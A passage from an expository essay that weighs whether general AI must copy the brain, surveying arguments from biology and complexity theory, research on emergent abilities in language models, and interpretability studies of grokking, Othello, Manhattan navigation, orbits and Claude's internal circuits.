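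He describes two other differences. Computers keep software separate from hardware, but a cell's genes encode the enzymes that read and copy those genes. Algorithms also work in a "small world", where data and rules define every problem in advance, while organisms live in a "large world" of scarce and misleading information and must first work out which problems matter.

Jaeger accepts that algorithms can be weakly emergent, but argues that organisms have a further kind of complexity because they produce the constraints that govern their own behaviour. He grants that computers can simulate self-producing systems, but thinks such simulations would remain incomplete and that no current AI system is self-producing. He considers AGI extremely unlikely within the current approach and expects that, if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biology laboratory.

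Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Jaeger's definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, so a program would not qualify just by solving every problem people gave it, though it could count as an AGI under the performance definition. His claim about ill-defined problems is easier to test and now looks weak. He wrote that double meanings cannot exist for a purely formal system, but today's language models can explain many puns. He could call that mimicry, but he would no longer be denying that a machine can perform the task.

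Whether simulation is enough depends on what is being simulated. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but simulated addition produces the actual sum. Rapaport thinks cognition is more like addition because it consists of processing information. Staying alive is more like the storm. Jaeger's argument is therefore more persuasive about life than about problem-solving.

In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed a related view called biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but not as digital computers do. In a brain, discrete spikes interact with continuous voltages, chemicals and electric fields, and a limited energy supply shapes the whole process. They also argue that the brain's levels cannot be separated, because large-scale activity and small-scale events continually shape each other. On their view, an engineer therefore could not separate the brain's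 algorithm from its biology.

If that were true of intelligent behaviour, no summary of the brain could be self-contained, which would strongly support the copying premise. But Milinkovic and Aru offer their view mainly as an account of what consciousness requires, and an AGI need not be conscious. Jaeger, by contrast, is concerned mostly with agency and general intelligence, and discusses consciousness only in passing. Very different combinations of synapses and cells can also produce the lobster's stomach rhythm, which shows that the levels are not always so tightly bound.

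### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, offer the kind of formal proof that Landgrebe and Smith do not. They regard the idea that cognition is a form of computation as useful, so they do not rule out a program that behaves like a person. They argue that nobody could find one by learning from data in a practical amount of time.

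In this thought experiment, an engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and human responses. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method. She must find a program, within a given length limit, that responds appropriately more often than random choice would, even if only slightly. These generous conditions make a proof of failure more striking.

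The proof uses a class of problems called NP, for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one seems hard. One example is planning a delivery route below a given length. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. For n = 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a method that always solved the engineer's problem in polynomial time could be used, with the help of random choices, to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, and that systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

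In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out that the informal argument concerns the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Assuming the usual belief about NP is correct, the proof shows that no fast method works for all such distributions, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Similarly, finding the shortest delivery route is hard in general but easy if every address is on one straight road.

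The proof does not rely on any facts about people. If it showed that human behaviour is unlearnable, it would also show that the weather is unlearnable, yet GraphCast has learned to forecast it. Language models also predict what people will write next far better than chance. The theorem concerns the worst case as problems grow, so these successes do not contradict it, but they suggest that human behaviour has patterns that the worst case lacks.

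To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy adds that they would also have to consider the particular learning system, because each system favours some patterns over others. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language and literature, includes a similar condition in its report of a talk by van Rooij, stating that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning will produce AGI. Even a repaired proof would not establish the copying premise, because it would rule out only one way of building a machine that does not copy the brain.

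## Abilities that appear as language models grow

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, and the model picks up abilities nobody programmed into it, such as adding numbers and passing exams. Some of these abilities seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough, and many researchers call them emergent. If simple artificial units can produce emergent abilities, that is evidence against the idea that emergence requires biological detail. But researchers disagree about how many of these abilities really appear suddenly, and about what "emergent" should mean.

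### Three-digit addition

The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in 2020 in several sizes. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

The largest model had probably not memorised the answers. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the test's addition problems and found only 17. The model's mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

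*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It defined an emergent ability as one that only larger models have, which implies that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. Wei, Tay and colleagues plotted published test results for several families of models against the amount of computation used in training. In most of the tests, the model saw a few solved examples in its prompt and received no further training. An ability counted as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to a certain model size and then rose well above chance.

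A machine that fails at a task may not lack an essential ingredient, although people often infer that it does. For example, the Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the architectural changes they had proposed.

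The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion performed close to chance. They suggest that better training data may be part of the reason.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of weights N grows:

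loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability that the model gets a given token right is then p = e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. But if an answer has n tokens and all of them must be right, the probability of a correct answer is about pⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
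|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A researcher who counts wrong tokens will see steady progress from the first model to the third. If the researcher counts only perfect answers, they will probably conclude that the first model can't do the task at all, because it has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

This calculation treats errors in different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models, but it still gives a rough idea of what happened with GPT-3. If the sum of two three-digit numbers had three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean getting each digit right 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. That is a large improvement, but it looks much less like an ability appearing from nothing.

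Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of how many answers were completely correct, the jumps became smooth curves. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers right than it would by chance.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a different way, because a model gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general pattern. Suppose a model's underlying skill at a question is

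z = a · log s + b

where s is its size, a and b are constants, and the model gets the point only if z exceeds a threshold. Skill rises steadily with the logarithm of size, but the score for that question jumps from 0 to 1. A test with questions of varying difficulty should show a more gradual rise, because models pass the thresholds at different sizes. This explanation therefore works best when the questions are about equally hard.

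Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their examples. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Two of them, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used those two methods. In a better test, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only the scoring. When they rescored LaMDA's answers to multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

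Schaeffer and colleagues also made an ability seem to appear suddenly by changing how they scored it. A family of small networks that recognise handwritten digits improves smoothly with size, but the improvement looked like a sudden jump when they counted a network as successful only if it classified every digit in a set correctly.

Some jumps may also be flukes. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods per task and about ten families of models. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper puts the number at about a million), and a few could show a jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were illusions, and did not rule out that language models can have real ones.

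### When the jump is what matters

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even in small models that scored near chance. They agreed that exact matching can hide gradual progress, but thought this was at best part of the explanation, partly because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer's work weakens that argument, since these tasks are also scored as all or nothing.

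A better reply is that many real tasks are all or nothing. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. If a task has 1,000 steps and every one must go right, a machine that is 99% accurate on each step will almost never finish it. At 99.9% it will succeed about 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. The machine's accuracy on each step improves gradually, but it still goes from useless to useful over a narrow range of accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a model may depend on what people want from it.

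These jumps matter for forecasting what machines will do, however they arise. But they are poor evidence of whether a network has reorganised itself, because the same jump would occur if every part of the network had improved slightly.

### A threshold in the loss

Some jumps in ability remain when answers are scored more finely. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights. They used the same basic design for every model and the same mixture of English and Chinese text, but varied the amount of text. They then tested the models on 12 sets of questions and compared the scores with each model's loss in predicting text.

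Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. The four tests were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects), a similar Chinese exam, and two versions of a set of school maths problems, one in English and one translated into Chinese.

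A threshold in the loss also explains why abilities seem to appear at a particular size. If every model trains on the same amount of text, the loss follows approximately

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls below η, it appears when the number of weights reaches N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α). A smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text, so size alone does not determine whether it has the ability.

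Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with finer measures. The average probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. Before the threshold, the models were therefore getting better at spreading probability evenly across the options, but not at answering the questions.

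This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump, but Du and colleagues used the finer measures only on the exams, so all-or-nothing scoring might still account for the jump on the maths problems. They also warn that the value of 2.2 applies only to their own training text, because losses on different texts can't be compared directly.

### Predicting a jump in advance

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to partly predict whether a larger model will have an emergent ability without training that model. It relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that had only seen a few examples in a prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved this point further towards weaker models.

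They described the pattern with two formulas:

score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which scores begin to rise. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results. They then reduce D to the handful of examples in a prompt to predict when a model will acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

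Snell and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions with the open OpenLLaMA models. They fit the formulas using only copies of a model with 3 billion weights, saved during training. Without fine-tuning, these copies did little or no better than chance. They then predicted the loss at which models with 7 and 13 billion weights would begin to improve, and all four predictions were within 0.1 of the correct loss. They could predict the jump on MMLU from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it, but a test of common sense required models trained with about half.

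These predictions were of jumps that had already happened. Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast, that Meta's Llama 2 family would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion weights. They could not check it because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. Their method is also much weaker than existing methods for predicting abilities that have already begun to improve. OpenAI has predicted a model's performance on such abilities from models trained with a thousandth of its computation.

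### The same model, trained again

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of small networks with hundreds of different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

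At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers fairly reliably, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Suppose that share is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one network of each size might see two failures followed by two successes, and report that the ability emerges at the third size. Another researcher using different random seeds might see it emerge at the second.

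The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. There was also a minimum size, as networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. But this minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights. Training it repeatedly from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset its last layers to random values 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, some copies scored close to zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The second group scored higher mostly because it had learned to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question.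 So part of the jump on MMLU, perhaps including the one Du and colleagues found, may come from learning the exam's format more than its subjects.

These results partly support both sides. Individual networks either have or lack some abilities, as Wei's definition suggests, but there is no single size at which those abilities appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same pattern during training. In language models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each, some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned to attend to the relevant parts of the text.

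*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, concludes that the way tests are scored explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps in ability. That seems right, but most of the careful experiments used models far smaller than today's best. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to see how much luck was involved.

### Abilities that appear when models learn to reason

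Reinforcement learning is now a supposed source of emergent abilities, along with size. Developers use it to train language models to reason, rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that the company took a model that had learned only to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. As training continued, the model's solutions grew longer and its scores rose. It also began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover this work, says that checking and reflection emerged without explicit instruction.

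R1-Zero stayed the same size throughout its training, so "emergent" here means only that nobody directly trained the behaviour. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists this as one of several definitions that language-model researchers use.

The main dispute is whether reinforcement learning creates such abilities or only makes existing ones easier to see. One test is to give the model many attempts at a problem before reinforcement learning. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts.

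*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models often solved a wider range of problems when given many attempts. The original models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did give it new ways to reason.

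Counting successes over many attempts can exaggerate the original model's ability, because some successes may be lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including it. Researchers therefore have to check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does create new abilities. On this view, training improves the simple steps a model can already perform, which lets it complete long chains of reasoning it did not produce before. As in the ten-token example, improving each step can multiply the chance of getting the whole chain right.

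More recent work suggests that at least some of the behaviour was present before reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models already go back over their work and check it, and that the training mainly teaches them when to do so. It also cites a finding that starting a model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright", recovers much of the benefit of the training. The original models had learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it by people correcting themselves, which helps explain these results.

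The two sides also disagree about what "latent" means. A language model gives almost any text a nonzero probability, so the mere possibility that it could have written a correct solution shows very little. An ability can reasonably be called latent if it would appear within a few hundred attempts, but not if it would take a trillion. By that standard, much of the improvement in these experiments probably came from latent abilities, although longer training or harder problems might produce new ones.

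### What this means for the argument about brains

Whether abilities arrive suddenly or gradually matters little for the argument about brains. No single unit in GPT-3 can add three-digit numbers, but the whole network can, so addition is emergent in the broadest sense. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes the physicist John Hopfield, who proposed in 1982 that useful computation could arise collectively from many simple, similar units. Language models have confirmed this for a far wider range of abilities than his small networks could, and they have no spikes, ion channels or neuromodulators.

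These abilities come partly from brains, as a defender of the copying premise can point out, because people wrote the training text. A model trained on random characters would learn nothing useful. But the text does not record the brain dynamics that the premise requires a machine to reproduce. A better reply for the defender is that the abilities in these experiments, such as adding numbers and passing multiple-choice exams, fall short of general intelligence.

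A jump in test scores doesn't show that a network is emergent in the physicist's sense. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* points out that phase transitions in physics, such as freezing, depend on a quantity such as temperature and not on the scale of the system. Wei and colleagues took their idea of emergence from Anderson, but he could explain why larger molecules behaved differently. A graph of test scores against model size doesn't explain why larger models behave differently, or provide the simpler description of the system that Krakauer and colleagues require.

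These studies come closest to such a description in Du's finding that one number, the loss, predicts the test scores of models of very different sizes. The loss works much like a summary variable in an effective theory, but it predicts only how well a model will do, not how the model produces its answers.

Some of these abilities may still be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Nobody has derived GPT-3's skill at addition from the rule for its units and the text it learned from, and even Snell's forecasts rely on measuring already trained models. This gives some support to the no-shortcut premise but none to the fidelity premise. Even if engineers can only find out what a network will be able to do by training it, they can still train it, and its units are about as simple as a model of a neuron can be.

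## Organisation that forms inside trained neural networks

Test scores don't show how a network does a task. Krakauer and colleagues think scores alone are not enough to call an ability emergent. In their view, the network must also have formed coarse-grained internal representations that produce the good performance and make it possible to explain or predict the network's behaviour without tracking every weight. Researchers have looked for such representations in networks that add numbers, play board games, navigate Manhattan and write text.

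### A standard for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and think the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold.

1. **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, into an organisation that needs a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
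4. **Novel bases.** The system acquires a small "alphabet" of building blocks that encodes the regularities in its data.
5. **Generalisation.** Abilities that arise from one task help with different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of emergent structure. They use "knowledge-out" emergence for systems with simple, untrained parts, such as a quartz crystal, which produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its atoms are arranged. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes its structure from a complicated environment, as a language model does from text. Training adjusts every weight individually and could copy the regularities of the data into the network one by one, so a claim of knowledge-in emergence needs evidence about the network's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Brains are also knowledge-in systems, so this distinction doesn't favour them over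 artificial networks.

### Addition on a clock

The clearest example comes from a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind most language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

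The network soon got all the training sums right but failed on most unseen sums, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents numbers as positions on a clock face with 113 hours. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far round the clock adding 1 moves you. The calculation has three steps.

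1. The network converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. It combines them to get the sine and cosine of the total angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. Adding angles on the clock gives the remainder automatically, because a full turn leads back to the start. When k is 1, 50 is at about 159° and 80 is at 255°. These add up to 414°, which is the same position as 54°, the angle for 17.

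With only one clock, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, which leaves little room for error. The network uses five clocks, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by altering the network. The network did no better than chance without the five key frequencies, but its loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else from its output. They also replaced 433 of its 512 main units with simple formulas based on the clocks, which raised the loss by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged.

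This network largely meets Krakauer's standard. Ten numbers, a sine and a cosine for each clock, summarise the activity of hundreds of units and predict the answer. Nobody programmed the network to use sines and cosines, so they are a good example of a novel basis. But the generalisation is narrower than Krakauer and colleagues mean, because unseen sums are still the same kind of task as the sums used in training.

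### What changed before the jump

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and see when it developed. They calculated two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, and the excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. A fall in the restricted loss means the clocks are adding more accurately, while a rise in the excluded loss means the network is relying less on memorised answers.

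For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the clocks. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the score on unseen sums barely changed. That score improved suddenly only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Training included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, and the clocks needed smaller weights than the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

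So the new organisation formed gradually, well before the jump in test accuracy. This fits the finding of Schaeffer and colleagues that smooth progress can underlie a sudden jump, but here researchers can also explain the progress. They could calculate both measures only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use, and they could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come.

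A network trained differently can also learn a different algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changes to the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same sums.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that learned to multiply instead. In earlier studies, these networks seemed to use every frequency at once, with no simple pattern, because researchers were describing them with the wrong variables. A simple pattern appears when researchers write each number as a power of some fixed number, because multiplying powers means adding exponents. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way and then uses clocks to add the exponents.

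### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap between their own. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves until it could continue a game with legal moves. The lists gave only the squares where players had moved, without the board or the rules.

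The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by training a probe, a small separate model that reads information from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce). The probe identified with high accuracy which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations to represent a different board. In at least some situations, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board.

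The first successful probes were nonlinear, so they did some calculation of their own, while simpler linear probes did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes can easily read the board in those terms, and the researchers could control the network's moves by adding or subtracting simple patterns of activation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models also learned the layout of the board when trained on the game.

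Krakauer and colleagues accept this as a possible case of emergence through compression, but think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the board to choose legal moves. That seems too harsh, given how well researchers can control its moves by editing the board. Their other doubt is harder to answer. It rests on an analysis that found a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb, inside the network instead of one compact model of the game.

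*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this doubt. The researchers trained networks on Othello and then gave them small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. If a network organises games by their boards, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. When trained to reconstruct the board, networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

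A network can therefore represent a board and use that representation to choose moves, but not rely on it for new tasks. It seems to keep mainly the details that affect which moves are legal, a kind of coarse-graining that groups different boards together. This suits the game the network was trained on but may be of little use for anything else.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan in an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, only 6% of its routes were valid. Someone with a good street map could easily find a new route after a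 wrong turn.

They also trained a network on random routes and tried to draw the map its directions implied. The resulting map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside that network and found an accurate map. They could identify nearly every intersection from the network's activations. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the correct turn for the new position.

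Most of the network's mistakes came from misidentifying the current intersection. It stores more than 4,000 intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long or unusual rides the pattern for the current intersection becomes weak enough for the network to confuse it with another. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

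But this defence works only for the network trained on random routes. Beckmann and colleagues found much poorer maps in the networks trained on shorter routes.

| Routes used in training | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Streets recovered by a probe | Rides completed despite frequent forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Shortest, with some variation | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
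| Random | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

Vafa's criticism of the networks trained on short routes therefore still holds. A network can give good directions using a good map or something much more limited, and researchers have to look inside it, or test it in unfamiliar conditions, to tell which. Good training data also seem to matter a great deal. Random routes visit the same intersection from many directions, which makes it more useful for the network to represent the intersection itself.

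### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025) also tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits learns Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. By contrast, a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

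In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of the network was partly to blame. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a separate token. The tokens started with random representations, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When a network was given 100 past positions, probes found accurate values for the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit. This resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When a network was given only two positions, probes found the gravitational force almost exactly. The researchers chose this limit because they already knew that Newton's laws need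 only two recent positions to predict the next one. Their simulations also kept the strength of the sun's gravity fixed, which made the task easier than Vafa's.

The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions than the one that represented forces. An ellipse is also a good coarse-graining of an orbit, because a few numbers summarise a long list of positions, but it wouldn't help with rockets or falling apples. A network can therefore form a useful effective theory of its training task without finding the deeper law that would apply to other problems. Liu and colleagues didn't alter the forces or ellipses represented inside their networks, so they have shown that the information is there but not that the networks use it.

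### Circuits in large language models

Nobody has worked out everything that happens inside a large language model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles particular prompts. They replaced part of the model with a substitute made of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Then they traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced an answer.

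"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine intermediate results, and that those results affect its answer. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal features for Texas became active before those for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the total and another to work out the last digit.

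But each graph of features covers only one prompt, and the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The substitute doesn't behave exactly like the original model, and the graphs don't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to attend to. Krakauer and colleagues quote the researchers' conclusion that the model's mechanisms can apparently be described faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", and compare this to a Rube Goldberg machine, which performs a simple task in an absurdly complicated way.

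An enormous graph is nearly the opposite of a coarse-grained description. But its size may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features, since the multiplication networks also looked complicated until someone described them with better variables. Nobody yet knows whether a much simpler description of a large language model exists.

### A global workspace

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a larger-scale form of organisation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which most processing is automatic and separate, but a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many parts of the brain can use it for speech, planning and reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of someone who can describe an image in her mind but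 not the circuits adjusting her posture.

The researchers used a new method, the Jacobian lens, to find the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" by averaging the effect of activations on later outputs across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of slopes, ∂yᵢ/∂hⱼ, that shows how much each output yᵢ changes for a small change in each activation hⱼ. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They report that the model can describe its contents, bring a concept into it on request, use it for intermediate steps of silent reasoning and pass its contents to many other computations. Much of the model's other processing happens outside the J-space.

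If this is right, it is the best candidate so far for coarse-grained organisation across a whole language model. But the lens is designed to find representations that the model is ready to put into words, so the model's ability to report them is not surprising. The other properties, especially the role in silent reasoning, are more informative. To meet Krakauer's standard fully, researchers would also need to predict the model's behaviour from the J-space while ignoring most of what happens outside it.

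Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the research was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the research, but independent researchers still need to repeat it on other companies' models.

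The finding would matter for the copying premise even if Claude is not conscious. In the workspace theory of the brain, neurons with long-range connections sustain activity and spread it across the cortex. A typical language model produces each token in one pass through its layers. If such a model has a similar workspace, then a workspace can form without the brain's mechanism for producing it.

### Capability, intelligence and the brain

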